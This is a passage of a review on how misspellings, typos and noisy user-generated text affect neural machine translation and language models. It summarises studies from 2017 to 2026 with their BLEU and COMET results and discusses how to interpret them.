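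Zheng and colleagues saw a related effect in language models that had not yet been trained to follow instructions. When a correctly spelled request was split into single characters, such a model replied with text like "I aam glade tio hear". The reply fit the user's request, which was about hosting guests, but the model had processed the request as if it were badly misspelled text and continued in that style. Its own misspellings then reinforced the pattern. Models trained on instructions and responses, with a clear marker between the two, answered in normal English. When they removed the marker from the training of a small model, the share of recognisable words in its answers fell from 79 to 7 percent.

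### What a reader sees

The scrambled German joke from Belinkov and Bisk's experiment produced several kinds of failure. The easiest to spot is a copied word. Nematus left "Buhcstbaen" ("letters") unchanged in its English output and turned "Wrot" ("word") into "Wred". Copying is right for an unfamiliar name, and the system can treat a misspelled word as one. The reader can at least see that something has gone wrong, and can look the word up or ask the writer.

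An omission leaves no such trace. Char2char's output didn't mention letters or their order, which was the whole point of the source sentence. The repeated phrases revealed the failure there, but a translation that drops one word and reads smoothly looks complete to anyone who can't read the source text.

Readers notice a wrong word only if it doesn't fit the context. charCNN made an obvious error when it rendered the joke's "the first and the last letter" as "the fat", a placeholder for an unknown word and then "bites". But if a system mistook "spectre" for "sceptre" in a text about kings, few readers would notice.

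Hallucinations range from endless repetition, which anyone can see, to plausible sentences unrelated to the source. *Survey of Hallucination in Natural Language Generation* (2022) warns that hallucinations are more likely to misinform people in neural translation than in older statistical translation, because neural output is more fluent. Someone who reads only Chinese would have no reason to doubt a grammatical sentence about deleting comments unless it didn't fit the context, such as an article about an election.

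Fluency is also a poor sign of quality in better systems. Peters and Martins swapped letters in more and more words of French sentences and used the language model GPT-2 to measure how natural the English translations were. The output of NLLB and GPT-3.5 stayed fluent as the errors increased, but its quality fell.

The probability a system assigns to its translation doesn't help much in detecting hallucinations either. Xu and colleagues tried looking for low-probability translations, but for German–English this did worse than guessing. A faithful translation with rare words can have a lower probability than a hallucination made of common words.

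### Hallucinations caused by small changes

*A Unified Definition of Hallucination* (2025) traces the word "hallucination" in machine translation to research on altered source texts. Lee and colleagues (2018) found that inserting a random token into a sentence could make the translation lose all connection to the source. They translated a sentence before and after a slight change and looked for a collapse in quality, a test that later researchers adapted. Researchers call such a collapse a hallucination under perturbation.

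In *The Curious Case of Hallucinations in Neural Machine Translation*, Raunak, Menezes and Junczys-Dowmunt (2021) proposed that some training sentences are so unusual that a network memorises them instead of learning a general rule that covers them. They argued that translations of such sentences are fragile because a small change to the source takes the network outside what it has memorised, and they supported this idea with experiments. Their account is compatible with that of Xu and colleagues, since it concerns which sentences are vulnerable, while Xu and colleagues describe what the network does when it fails.

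The systems in these studies each translated between one pair of languages. In *Hallucinations in Large Multilingual Translation Models*, Guerreiro, Alves and colleagues (2023) repeated the test with larger systems: three versions of M2M-100 (which covers 100 languages and has up to 12 billion parameters), the compact SMaLL100, and the March 2023 version of ChatGPT. They altered English sentences with misspellings, capitalisation errors or an extra token at the start, and had the systems translate them into 31 languages. They counted a case only if the original translation was acceptable and the new one scored below 3 on a version of BLEU, meaning it shared almost nothing with the reference.

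Such collapses were rare. ChatGPT and all versions of M2M-100 produced none for the five languages with the most training text. For the seven with the least, average rates ranged from 0.06 percent for ChatGPT to 0.30 percent for the largest M2M-100, or about one altered sentence in 340. Larger versions of M2M-100 were not clearly safer for these seven languages, since the smallest had a rate of 0.26 percent. These figures combine all three kinds of change, so the rate for misspellings alone could be higher or lower. Sentences that a system translated very well before they were altered were almost as likely to fail as the others.

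ChatGPT failed in different ways, by answering in the wrong language, adding material or declining to translate. In one case, the reason given for declining was that the sentence was in English and so couldn't be translated into Vietnamese. Most of these failures disappeared when Guerreiro and colleagues asked for another attempt, which suggests that they came more from an unlucky choice of tokens than from an inability to translate the sentences.

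For languages with little training text, misspellings are also far from the main cause of hallucinations. Guerreiro and colleagues used a different method to look for them in translations of unaltered text. Between these languages and English, in both directions, the three M2M-100 systems had average rates of 11 to 15 percent. (A few very bad cases pulled the averages up, and the medians were between 1 and 3 percent.)

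More recent work examines other causes and kinds of failure. *Multi-Hypothesis Distillation of Multilingual Neural Translation Models for Low-Resource Languages* (2025) describes hallucination as well known but atypical in translation, and examines how it depends on the way one system learns from another's output. *Why do Large Language Models Fail in Low-resource Translation?* (2026) counts how often a large language model answers in the wrong language or adds an unrequested explanation, much as ChatGPT did in 2023. Neither paper measures how often misspellings cause such failures, so the best available rates for large systems still come from models more than three years old.

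## How badly did misspellings damage earlier neural systems?

In February 2017, Google Translate produced good German from an English complaint about a restaurant bill. Heigold, Neumann and van Genabith (2017), in *How Robust Are Character-Based Word Embeddings in Tagging and MT*, then swapped a few neighbouring characters in the complaint and translated it again. "To" became "ot", "menu" became "mneu", "on" became "no" and the price "10.74" became "1.074". This time Google Translate left "ot" and "Mneu" in the German and translated "no" as "nicht" ("not"). A human reader can correct nearly all of these errors, but can't tell that the price was originally 10.74.

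To measure the damage, Heigold and colleagues trained two German–English systems on clean text. One split the German into subword pieces and the other built up each word from its letters. They tested both on news articles, giving each letter a 5 percent chance of changing places with its neighbour or, in a separate test, of turning into a random character. A six-letter word then has about a one-in-four chance of containing an error. In a third test, they scrambled every word, leaving only the first and last letters in place. The BLEU scores were:

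| Errors in the German text | Subword system | Letter-based system |
|---|---|---|
| None | 31.6 | 30.7 |
| Swapped letters | 19.8 | 25.0 |
| Random characters | 16.1 | 21.7 |
| Every word scrambled | 3.6 | 5.4 |

Swapped letters reduced the subword system's score by over a third and the letter-based system's by less than a fifth. But the letter-based system lost this advantage on a mixture of the three kinds of error in which half the sentences were clean, scoring 21.1 to the subword system's 21.9. The 21.1 is hard to explain, since the same system scored slightly higher when every sentence was exposed to random characters.

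The errors weren't very realistic either. The random characters included digits and symbols, which produced words like "lin4" and "tran&awtion". Heigold and colleagues urged caution because they had used only a few idealised kinds of error.

### Real and artificial errors in TED talks

Later the same year, Belinkov and Bisk tested translation into English from French, German and Czech, adding errors that people had really made. The test sentences, 800 to 1,400 per language, came from transcripts of TED talks. Belinkov and Bisk used already trained versions of char2char and Nematus for German and Czech. They trained charCNN themselves, on 122,000 to 235,000 translated sentences from other parts of the TED collection, and it is the only system with a French result.

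They tested the real errors they had collected and each of their four kinds of synthetic noise separately. Swaps of neighbouring letters and shuffles of all letters between the first and last affected every word of four letters or more, while shuffles of the whole word and neighbouring-key errors affected every word. For the real errors, the program chose at random from a lookup table that held between two and three misspellings of each listed word on average.

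Belinkov and Bisk reported these BLEU scores, to which the inner shuffle would add little, since in French and Czech it did about as much damage as the swaps:

| Source language and system | Clean | Natural errors | Swap | Neighbouring key | Full shuffle |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| French, charCNN | 42.54 | 17.42 | 10.52 | 8.26 | 1.71 |
| German, charCNN | 34.79 | 14.02 | 9.25 | 6.40 | 1.02 |
| German, char2char | 29.97 | 12.68 | 5.68 | 2.96 | 0.28 |
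| German, Nematus | 34.22 | 10.68 | 3.39 | 0.61 | 0.29 |
| Czech, charCNN | 25.99 | 10.20 | 6.56 | 7.13 | 1.50 |
| Czech, char2char | 25.71 | 11.42 | 3.90 | 2.88 | 0.25 |
| Czech, Nematus | 29.65 | 11.88 | 2.94 | 1.41 | 0.66 |

Natural errors lowered the systems' scores by 56 to 69 percent, and neighbouring-key errors lowered them by 73 to 98 percent. Nematus scored 0.61, which means its English shared almost no word sequences with the reference translations, although a person could still read most of the German.

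The natural errors changed fewer than half of the German words, because the table had no entry for the rest, while the neighbouring-key errors changed all of them. Comparing the two therefore doesn't show that real errors are easier to translate than artificial ones. The comparison between swaps and neighbouring-key errors has the same problem, because the swaps left short words unchanged.

Nematus, the only one of the three systems that uses subword pieces, did worst on swaps and neighbouring-key errors in both languages. This agrees with most of Heigold and colleagues' results. However, Nematus scored highest on natural Czech errors. The systems also trained on different texts, and charCNN had the advantage of training on TED talks, so the table doesn't show which design was best.

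Belinkov and Bisk also ran text with the natural errors through Google Translate. Its score fell from 43.3 to 16.7 for French, from 38.7 to 18.6 for German and from 26.5 to 12.3 for Czech. So the weakness wasn't limited to research systems trained on small amounts of text.

### What happened at lower error rates

The natural errors affected 40 to 51 percent of the words in the test sets, and most of the synthetic errors affected every word they could. People misspell only a few percent of words in ordinary messages, so the scores are a poor guide to how much misspellings would have damaged the translation of a typical email.

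The lookup table also made the errors less natural than their origin suggests. If one learner had once misspelled a common word, the program misspelled it every time. It was also as likely to choose a rare misspelling as a frequent one. It mostly changed short words, altering only 25 percent of words with more than four letters in German and 32 percent in Czech.

Belinkov and Bisk also examined lower rates of misspelling. They plotted Nematus and char2char's scores on German as the share of altered words rose, using natural errors, swaps and full shuffles, and concluded that even small amounts of noise caused substantial drops.

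Karpukhin, Levy and colleagues (2019), in *Training on Synthetic Noise Improves Robustness to Natural Noise in Machine Translation*, published exact figures for a similar test. They used the same collection of talks and the same kind of lookup table, but the program replaced a word only some of the time. Their system was a transformer, the network design that most large language models use, and it computed each word's representation from its letters as charCNN does. When they trained it on clean text, its BLEU scores were as follows, with the share of misspelled words in brackets:

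| Source language | Clean | Few errors | More errors | Most errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| German | 34.20 | 32.73 (2.4%) | 27.93 (9.7%) | 12.49 (39.4%) |
| French | 39.61 | 37.34 (3.3%) | 30.48 (13.5%) | 11.48 (53.7%) |
| Czech | 27.48 | 26.63 (1.6%) | 24.31 (6.1%) | 16.64 (24.5%) |

The German results at the two extremes are close to charCNN's 34.79 and 14.02, so the newer design alone didn't solve the problem.

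In all nine tests with errors, the system lost between 0.44 and 0.68 BLEU points for each 1% of words misspelled. The loss was roughly proportional to the number of errors, with no sign of a harmless error rate or a sudden collapse.

At 2.4 percent, which is close to the 2.18 percent estimated for English Reddit comments, the German system lost about 1.5 points, or 4 percent of its score. That is a small loss on average, but it wasn't spread evenly. If the errors fell independently, about 39 percent of 20-word sentences contained one, and those sentences must account for nearly the whole loss:

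$$\frac{34.20 - 32.73}{0.39} \approx 3.8$$

So an affected sentence lost roughly four BLEU points, though this is only an estimate because BLEU for a whole test set isn't an exact average over its sentences. The effect on a reader can vary widely, since one misspelling might make a sentence lose its most important word while another might change nothing.

Whether small amounts of noise caused "substantial" drops depends on what counts as small. The German system lost nearly a fifth of its score when one word in ten was misspelled, but at one in forty, most users would have noticed only an occasional bad sentence.

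### Testing on Reddit comments

Inserted errors can't show how a system handles text as people actually post it, so Michel and Neubig (2018), in *MTNT*, collected Reddit comments in English, French and Japanese and had professionals translate them. They illustrated the problem with a sentence of their own, "#nlproc is actualy f*ing hARD tbh" ("nlproc" is natural language processing and "tbh" is "to be honest"). In May 2018, Google Translate's French version meant roughly that "#nlproc" was in the process of doing something, followed by "hard hb". The translation dropped the misspelled "actualy", but the slang, the capitals and the half-hidden swear word also caused trouble.

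Most Reddit comments are fairly ordinary, so Michel and Neubig filtered for unusual ones. In English and French, a comment had to contain at least one word that was missing from a large collection of cleaner text. In all three languages, it also had to contain a line to which a language model trained on the cleaner text assigned a very low probability. They then removed the most ordinary cases and the most extreme ones, such as pictures made of punctuation marks. After translation, they checked about 1,000 sentences by hand for each direction and used these as test sets.

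The estimate of 2.18 percent for English comes from a spell-checker, which found only 0.21 errors per 100 words in a standard set of news articles. Since Michel and Neubig selected comments for looking unusual, the rate for Reddit as a whole is probably lower. Their French figure, 4.60, is less reliable because they counted errors with Microsoft Word, which seemed to treat names as misspellings and reported 2.78 errors per 100 words even in news articles.

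Michel and Neubig trained standard translation systems of the time on existing collections of translated text, such as proceedings of the European Parliament for French. They compared the BLEU scores on Reddit with those on established test sets, then gave the systems some further training on Reddit comments:

| Direction | Established test sets | Reddit | Reddit, after further training |
|---|---|---|---|
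| English to French | 33.0 to 33.5 | 21.8 | 29.7 |
| French to English | 28.9 to 30.8 | 23.3 | 30.3 |
| English to Japanese | 14.5 to 20.8 | 9.0 | 12.5 |
| Japanese to English | 13.3 to 20.8 | 6.7 | 9.8 |

English–French fell by more than 11 points, but the two scores come from different texts, so misspellings may not account for all of the drop. Peters and Martins point out that the effect of noise is hard to isolate without corrected copies of the comments.

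Karpukhin and colleagues' system lost at most 0.68 points for each percent of words misspelled. At that rate, the 2.18 percent misspelled here would explain about 1.5 of the 11 points. This estimate is crude because the rate comes from another system and other languages. It could easily be off by a factor of two, but even then most of the drop would have other causes.

Michel and Neubig's examples support this. One French comment, which has a casual spoken word order but no misspellings, says that the writer misses sulking in the underground and asks whether that's bad. Their system turned this into a statement about not knowing "what is going on in the metro" and called it "a serious matter". In another comment, it changed "upvotes", an English word that French Reddit users have borrowed, to "Yupvoots". The systems had been trained on parliamentary French and very little casual conversation.

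Karpukhin and colleagues trained their system on text with artificial misspellings, which made it much better at translating misspelled talks. On the Reddit comments, the same training changed the score by only half a point, down for English–French and up for French–English. They called this finding preliminary because they hadn't tried many variants of the training, but they suspected that misspellings were a small part of what made social media hard to translate. Many unusual spellings there, such as "catho" for "catholique", are deliberate and far from the standard form, so training on random misspellings doesn't help.

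In *Understanding the Impact of UGC Specificities on Translation Quality*, Rosales Núñez, Seddah and Wisniewski (2021) argued that an average score on user-generated content (UGC) is far from a reliable measure of how well a system translates it. They built a new test set in which annotators had marked each kind of departure from standard language, so that researchers could measure the effects separately.

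### The robustness competitions of 2019 and 2020

The Conference on Machine Translation (WMT) holds yearly competitions in which teams translate the same texts. In 2019, it added one for robustness, using new Reddit comments collected in the same way as MTNT. *Findings of the First Shared Task on Machine Translation Robustness* (Li, Michel and colleagues, 2019) reports that 11 teams took part. The best system, from Naver Labs Europe, scored 47.9 on French–English, compared with a baseline of 25.6, and 41.4 on English–French, compared with 22.1. Professional translators gave its French–English output an average rating of 85 out of 100.

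Much of this improvement had little to do with noise. A large transformer from Charles University in Prague beat the baseline by more than 10 points before it had seen any Reddit comments. Further training on Reddit added only a little over 2 points, compared with about 8 for the older kind of system used as the baseline. Naver gained more than 5 points by cleaning its training data, for instance by removing supposed translations that were in the wrong language. Li and colleagues found that the stronger systems were better by almost every measure. The low scores of 2018 were therefore partly due to systems that were weak at translation in general.

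Li and colleagues found that the top systems differed in how well they handled capitals, emojis, unusual punctuation and colloquial phrases. For example, one system left "QUI VA PARTOUT" in French, while Naver's correctly translated it as "THAT GOES EVERYWHERE". None of the differences Li and colleagues described concerned spelling. They suggested that future competitions should control the kind of noise and separate its effects from those of unfamiliar subject matter.

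The 2020 competition moved further from spelling and focused on unfamiliar kinds of text. In *Findings of the WMT 2020 Shared Task on Machine Translation Robustness*, Specia, Li and colleagues (2020) describe three test sources: comments by Wikipedia editors, Reddit comments and short sentences from a collection of recorded speech. They deliberately chose difficult Wikipedia comments, with many insults and idioms. For most of the tests, the teams got no training examples of the kind of text they had to translate.

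Human judges looked for "catastrophic" errors, which critically change the meaning, such as a lost negation, a wrong name or an insult that isn't in the source. They found them in 49 to 76 percent of the English–German translations of Wikipedia comments, 36 to 51 percent of the translations of Reddit comments and 6 to 15 percent of those from the speech collection.

These rates are probably too high, because the judges also found catastrophic errors in 23 percent of the professional translations of the Wikipedia comments and in 16 to 18 percent of those for Reddit. Specia and colleagues suspect that some judges misunderstood the instructions and marked faithful translations of insults as toxic. The machine translations were still clearly worse than the human ones. However, the judges sorted errors by their effect on the translation, with "other" as the largest category, and nobody recorded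 how many errors began with a misspelled word.

The human ratings also cast doubt on BLEU as a measure for such text. BLEU scores and human ratings had agreed closely in 2019. In 2020, one commercial system had one of the best BLEU scores for translating Reddit comments from Japanese into English, but the lowest average rating from human judges.

Only two teams in the 2020 competition specifically tried to improve robustness, and both added artificial noise to their training text. Naver found that this helped with noisy input but not with unfamiliar kinds of text, while the other team got better results without it. A third team's system, built for news, scored higher on the competition's noisy texts than on the standard news test, apparently because training on varied text had already made it somewhat robust.

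### A single full stop

Jwalapuram (2023), in *Pulling Out All The Full Stops*, tested whether adding or removing a final punctuation mark, a smaller change than a misspelling, could disrupt commercial systems. In December 2022, Google, DeepL and Microsoft's paid services translated German, Ukrainian and Japanese sentences into English with and without the mark. Jwalapuram counted the two translations as inconsistent if their similarity, measured by matching sequences of characters, fell below 75 out of 100. A full stop or question mark carried over into the English didn't count as a difference.

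As a comparison, Jwalapuram also attached a random character to the last word, which is close to a real typing slip. The table gives the range across the three services:

| Added to the end of the sentence | German | Ukrainian | Japanese |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full stop | 0.0–8.3% | 0.8–12.6% | 20.6–30.7% |
| Question mark | 8.3–13.5% | 20.8–23.9% | 25.4–35.8% |
| Random character | 6.5–10.4% | 9.1–13.4% | 18.8–27.1% |

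Some of these changes were serious. DeepL translated one Ukrainian sentence as "If you ever want to write to me again" when it had no full stop and as "If ever you do not want to write to me" when it had one. Adding a question mark to a German headline about Lake Tahoe changed the translation from "polluted by the germ change" to "contaminated by gerrymandering".

Other changes were harmless or even improved the translation. Sentences without a full stop tended to be translated as short headlines and those with one as complete sentences, presumably because headlines in the training text have no full stop. A question mark can also justify a different word order in English. When Jwalapuram added a full stop, average quality barely changed, and DeepL's translations from Ukrainian got slightly better.

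The random character lowered the average character-matching score by less than one point out of 100 in every language and service. COMET scores fell much more, by 21 points for DeepL's translations from German. (Jwalapuram used an older version of COMET, whose scores aren't comparable with COMET-22's.) But COMET scores also fell by 25 points when Jwalapuram attached a random character to an otherwise perfect English sentence. So if a system copied the stray character into its translation, its COMET score would have dropped sharply even if every other word was right.

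## How well do current translation systems cope with misspellings?

Large multilingual systems and language models lose far less quality to misspellings than the systems of 2017 and 2018 did, but they still lose some, and the loss varies by language. The best measurements come from Peters and Martins, who tested one older kind of system and three newer ones on the same misspelled sentences.

### Four systems, the same errors

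Peters and Martins tested the systems on text from FLORES-200, a collection of sentences translated into about 200 languages. The systems translated from English into German, French, Korean and Portuguese, and from each of these into English. In each test, the researchers added only one kind of error to the source text, in 10 to 100 percent of the words.

OPUS represented the older kind of system, while NLLB, Tower and GPT-3.5 (the November 2023 version) were newer. The four had similar COMET scores on clean text. From French into English, OPUS scored 89.21 and NLLB scored 89.25. The largest gap between OPUS and the best system was 3.9 points, from English into German.

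To express each system's decline as a single number, Peters and Martins fitted a straight line to its losses. Let $L(p)$ be the change in the COMET score when a share $p$ of the words contain an error. The line has to pass through zero, since a text without errors loses nothing:

$$L(p) \approx \beta p$$

They call $\beta$ the COMET-slope. It is the number of points the system would lose if every word contained an error, so a slope near zero is good. From English into French, the slopes were:

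| Kind of error | OPUS | NLLB | Tower | GPT-3.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swapped letters | −71.02 | −21.81 | −18.70 | −4.46 |
| Dropped letter | −64.33 | −21.56 | −18.64 | −7.32 |
| Doubled letter | −47.42 | −3.60 | −2.88 | −1.32 |
| Neighbouring key | −73.35 | −25.07 | −27.13 | −8.17 |

Swapped letters reduced OPUS's translation quality about 16 times as much as GPT-3.5's. Doubled letters barely affected the three newer systems, perhaps because all the original letters remain in order.

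Results were similar for the other languages. Across all 32 combinations of four error types and eight translation directions, OPUS declined most steeply every time, and GPT-3.5 declined least in 31. The exception was doubled letters in Korean-to-English translation, where NLLB declined slightly less.

GPT-3.5 was generally weakest on Korean. Swapped letters lowered its score by 20.89 points from Korean into English, but by only 3.76 to 6.78 points in the other seven directions. OPUS lost fewer points from Korean than from any other language, so Korean errors aren't simply harder. GPT-3.5 may have been trained on too little Korean to recognise misspelled words, but OpenAI hasn't published what its training text contained.

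### Why size isn't the whole explanation

The newer systems are all at least 14 times larger than the OPUS models (assuming this is true of GPT-3.5, whose size OpenAI keeps secret), and they all handle many languages. One or both of these differences might explain their better results, so Peters and Martins ran the English–French swap test on three more systems.

A large multilingual system can still break down on misspelled text. Two of the systems tested, M2M-100 with 1.2 billion parameters and a version of NLLB with 1.3 billion, are multilingual encoder-decoder models. M2M-100 lost nearly as much quality as OPUS, while this version of NLLB declined about as much as the 3.3-billion-parameter version in the main comparison.

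Larger models may still cope better with misspellings. The third system, an NLLB model with 600 million parameters, fell between the two extremes, but its developers had trained it to imitate a much larger model, so it differs from the others in more than size. Tower has twice as many parameters as NLLB, yet it lost more from keyboard errors in seven of the eight directions.

None of the systems whose design is public used a technique meant to make it robust, and Peters and Martins leave the cause open. The training text is an obvious candidate, because text from the web contains many misspellings. *Evaluating Robustness of Large Language Models Against Multilingual Typographical Errors* offers some support for this. One of the language models tested, a 4-billion-parameter version of Qwen3, performed better with the realistic typos of the MULTYPO program than with random ones, as one would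 expect of a model trained on real typos. For translation, however, the difference was statistically significant only when 70 percent of the words had typos.

### What an ordinary number of mistakes costs

Hardly anyone misspells every word, so the slopes need converting to a realistic error rate. At 2.18 percent, the estimate for English Reddit comments, a system should lose 0.0218 times its slope. For OPUS, translating from English into French with swapped letters, that makes

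$$0.0218 \times 71.02 \approx 1.5$$

points. This is an average over the whole text. If about 36 percent of 20-word sentences contain an error and the others lose nothing, the affected sentences must account for the entire loss:

$$\frac{0.0218 \times 71.02}{0.36} \approx 4.3$$

| System | Average loss over the text | Loss per affected sentence |
|---|---|---|
| OPUS | 1.5 | 4.3 |
| NLLB | 0.5 | 1.3 |
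| Tower | 0.4 | 1.1 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.1 | 0.3 |

When scores differ by 0.56 points, COMET-22 matches human judgments about 80 percent of the time. By that standard, people would probably notice the drop in quality with OPUS, might notice it with NLLB and Tower, and wouldn't notice it with GPT-3.5.

The calculation assumes that the loss stays proportional to the number of errors all the way down to 2 percent, which nobody can read off the slope. Fitting a line through zero gives

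$$\beta = \frac{\sum_i p_i L(p_i)}{\sum_i p_i^2}$$

so each test counts in proportion to the square of its error rate. If the rates rose in steps of ten percentage points, the test at 10 percent contributed about a quarter of 1 percent to the slope, and the three tests at 80 percent and above contributed 64 percent. In effect, the calculation uses text in which nearly every word is wrong to predict the result for text in which nearly every word is right.

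The true loss could be smaller or larger than predicted. An isolated error leaves the rest of the sentence intact, which makes the misspelled word easier to guess and the loss smaller. But a translation that is already useless can't get much worse, so a fragile system may lose most of its quality at low error rates and then level off. For OPUS, this would make the true loss at low rates larger than 1.5 points. Karpukhin and colleagues' older system did lose BLEU points roughly in proportion to the error rate from about 2 percent upwards, which gives some support to the assumption of proportional loss.

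Errors also tend to cluster, so they may affect fewer than 36 percent of sentences but cause a larger loss in each. The loss also depends on the kind of error. GPT-3.5's average loss would be nearly 0.2 points with neighbouring-key errors, but only 0.03 with doubled letters.

### Reddit and Twitter

Peters and Martins also tested the four systems on Reddit comments from the MTNT collection. The systems' COMET scores for translation from English into French were 77.51 for OPUS, 79.20 for NLLB, 80.65 for Tower and 81.33 for GPT-3.5. OPUS trailed GPT-3.5 by 3.8 points on these comments, compared with 1.1 points on clean FLORES sentences.

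By the calculation above, misspellings should widen the gap between these two systems by about 1.5 points. The gap actually grew by 2.7 points, and the rest of the increase presumably comes from slang and other features of Reddit. Further training on Reddit comments raised OPUS's score by 1.9 points and NLLB's by 1.7, which put NLLB slightly ahead of Tower in this direction.

To isolate the effect of the errors, Peters and Martins used MultiLexNorm's posts, mostly from Twitter, and their corrected copies. They had no reference translations, so they used COMETKiwi, a relative of COMET that estimates a translation's quality from the source text alone.

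Let $x_c$ be the corrected post, $y_c$ the system's translation of it, and $y_n$ the system's translation of the original, uncorrected post. The loss in estimated quality is

$$\Delta QE = QE(x_c, y_c) - QE(x_c, y_n)$$

The metric compares both translations with the corrected post, so the misspellings can't affect the scores directly. A result near zero means the errors made little difference.

| Direction | OPUS | NLLB | Tower | GPT-3.5 |
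|---|---|---|---|---|
| English to German | 6.54 | 2.73 | 1.74 | 1.15 |
| English to Spanish | 4.51 | 2.16 | 1.50 | 0.72 |
| German to English | 4.04 | 2.70 | 2.18 | 1.32 |
| Spanish to English | 2.80 | 2.39 | 1.98 | 0.91 |

GPT-3.5 again lost the least and OPUS the most. OPUS lost three to six times as much as GPT-3.5 on these posts, compared with 9 to 20 times as much with swapped letters in German, French and Portuguese. Swaps seem to be unusually easy for GPT-3.5, so the slopes for swaps exaggerate its advantage on real text. The annotators had also changed deliberate abbreviations, so not all of the loss in the table comes from misspellings.

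Correcting a post often changed the wording of its translation even when the estimated quality barely changed. Peters and Martins measured how far the translations of the original and corrected posts overlapped, using a version of BLEU on which identical texts score 100. GPT-3.5's translations scored between 83 and 89. NLLB's wording was more stable than Tower's in three of the four directions, although its estimated quality fell further in all four.

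Current systems can still drop a misspelled word while producing a fluent translation. *When the Gold Standard isn't Necessarily Standard* (Nishimwe, Sagot and Bawden, 2025) gives examples from Gemma 2, a 9-billion-parameter language model from Google. One source sentence was "Im lateraly cryign and shakigm rn", where "lateraly" means "literally" and "rn" means "right now". Gemma's French translation means "I'm crying and shaking right now". It translates "cryign" and "shakigm" correctly but omits "lateraly", and a French reader couldn't tell from the translation that a word is missing.

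The translation of a French post was worse. The post began "Thomas stoplé qitte nabila", where "stoplé" is "s'il te plaît" ("please") spelled roughly as it sounds. Gemma treated it as a form of the English word "stop" and wrote "Thomas stopped, quit Nabila", which turned the writer's plea into a statement about Thomas.

### Typos in twelve languages

*Evaluating Robustness of Large Language Models Against Multilingual Typographical Errors* covers newer models and more languages. It tests 18 open models from three families, Gemma 3, Qwen3 and OLMo 2, with 1 to 13 billion parameters. For translation, it samples 500 FLORES-200 sentences to translate into English and 500 to translate out of it, and uses MULTYPO to add typos at rates of 10, 40 and 70 percent. Before each sentence, the prompt includes three examples that pair source text containing typos with correct translations.

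Translation quality fell in all three families as typos increased. For one model, the 4-billion-parameter Gemma 3, the researchers compared MULTYPO with two other sources of errors: a cruder program that ignores the keyboard, and real changes from Wikipedia's edit history. The scores are for tests with English, German, French and Hindi:

| Error rate | MULTYPO | Cruder program | Wikipedia edits |
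|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 35.35 | 35.47 | 35.20 |
| 40% | 31.39 | 30.16 | 28.12 |
| 70% | 29.68 | 24.21 | 22.47 |

At an error rate of 10 percent, the source of the errors made almost no difference. At higher rates, the Wikipedia errors did the most damage, which is evidence against the idea that models handle real mistakes easily because they have seen them before. However, the Wikipedia collection includes edits that replaced one word with another of a different meaning, which no system could undo. The comparison also starts at 10 percent, so it shows the effect of adding more errors but not the effect of the first few.

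In the study, typos harmed translation into English more than translation from English. The typos were always in the source text, so typos in other languages did more harm than typos in English. The difference tended to be clearest for languages with little training text and their own scripts, such as Armenian and Georgian.

Peters and Martins's slopes also show larger losses when translating into English than out of it, but only for language models. They tested four languages with four kinds of error, which gives 16 comparisons for each system. The language models, Tower and GPT-3.5, each lost more into English in 14 of the 16. OPUS lost less into English in all 16, and NLLB in 9.

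A likely reason is that language models read far more English than anything else during training, so they know English words well enough to recognise them in damaged form. A system like OPUS learns from sentences paired with their translations and sees about as much of one language as of the other. (Comparing COMET scores across different target languages is risky, so the consistency of the pattern matters more here than the size of any one difference.)

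Other results from the MULTYPO experiments don't measure translation alone. They average it with four other tasks: judging whether one statement follows from another, answering questions about a passage, answering exam questions, and solving maths problems. Typos in 10 percent of words lowered the average score by 9.9 percent for the smallest Gemma model and 3.7 percent for the largest. For Qwen, the drops were 5.7, 8.2 and 5.7 percent from smallest to largest, so size brought no clear benefit.

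The losses by language are also averages over tasks. Gemma lost 11.9 percent in Russian and 10.6 percent in Bengali but only 1.5 percent in German, and it did slightly better in English with typos than without. The researchers conclude that English is consistently among the most robust languages. That doesn't fit Qwen, which lost more in English (5.6 percent) than in French (3.3 percent).

Maths problems pull these averages down. Qwen's maths score fell from about 40 to 27 when 70 percent of words had typos. A single misread word can make a maths answer wrong, whereas a translation with one wrong word is still mostly right, so these averages can't be used to judge how much typos harm translation. For the same reason, the findings that models don't become more robust when they are trained to follow instructions or given more examples may not hold for translation.

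Peters and Martins emphasise how much robustness has improved and the MULTYPO researchers emphasise the losses that remain, but their conclusions are compatible. Peters and Martins's own slopes predict that NLLB and Tower would lose about two COMET points when translating from English into French if one word in ten had swapped letters, a loss large enough for readers to notice.

Neither experiment included a leading commercial model from 2025 or 2026. Such models would probably do better than GPT-3.5 or a 13-billion-parameter open model, but this is a guess based on the general trend. It may not hold for every language, since GPT-3.5 had trouble with Korean.

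### Misspelled instructions and beginners' English

People who translate with a chatbot also write an instruction, which they can misspell. In *How Important is 'Perfect' English for Machine Translation Prompts?*, Schmidtová, Bafna and colleagues (2025) added errors to four well-tested instructions and left the source text unchanged. One version began "Tranzlate dhiss from", followed by the names of the languages. Six models, including GPT-4o-mini and Gemini 2.0 Flash, then translated from Czech into Ukrainian, German into English and English into Chinese.

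Spelling mistakes did more harm than clumsy phrasing. Schmidtová and colleagues measured the correlation between translation quality and the altered instruction's similarity to the original, where 1 is a perfect correlation and 0 is none. It was 0.75 for words spelled by ear, 0.49 for a mixture of common misspellings and typos, and 0.18 for the simplified phrases of a language learner. These figures measure how steadily quality fell, not how far it fell. The user's choice among the four original instructions usually mattered more than the mistakes in it.

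Much of the drop in automatic scores came from models adding remarks, repeating the source text or answering in the wrong language, rather than from worse translations. A person could often pick out a good translation from the surrounding text. GPT-4o-mini added little, and its lower scores more often reflected worse translations. COMET scores can also hide a serious failure, since a Russian translation may score highly when the user asked for Ukrainian.

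Models often produced valid translations even when the instruction was severely misspelled, as in one that began "Reaajaky fgo trormm". Schmidtová and colleagues had kept the names of the two languages and the source text intact, and these were apparently enough to reveal the task. A misspelled instruction is therefore a much smaller problem than a misspelled source text, which contains the words the system has to translate.

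Many people write to chatbots in English as a second language, so their messages can combine typos with unusual grammar. Liu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Individual and Combined Effects of English as a Second Language and Typos*, tested this combination on ChatGPT-5.2, DeepSeek-V3.2 and two small open models. One program rewrote standard English as a beginner might write it, using patterns typical of speakers of eight first languages, and MULTYPO added the typos. None of the six tests involved translation, but two of the models are much more recent than those in the translation experiments.

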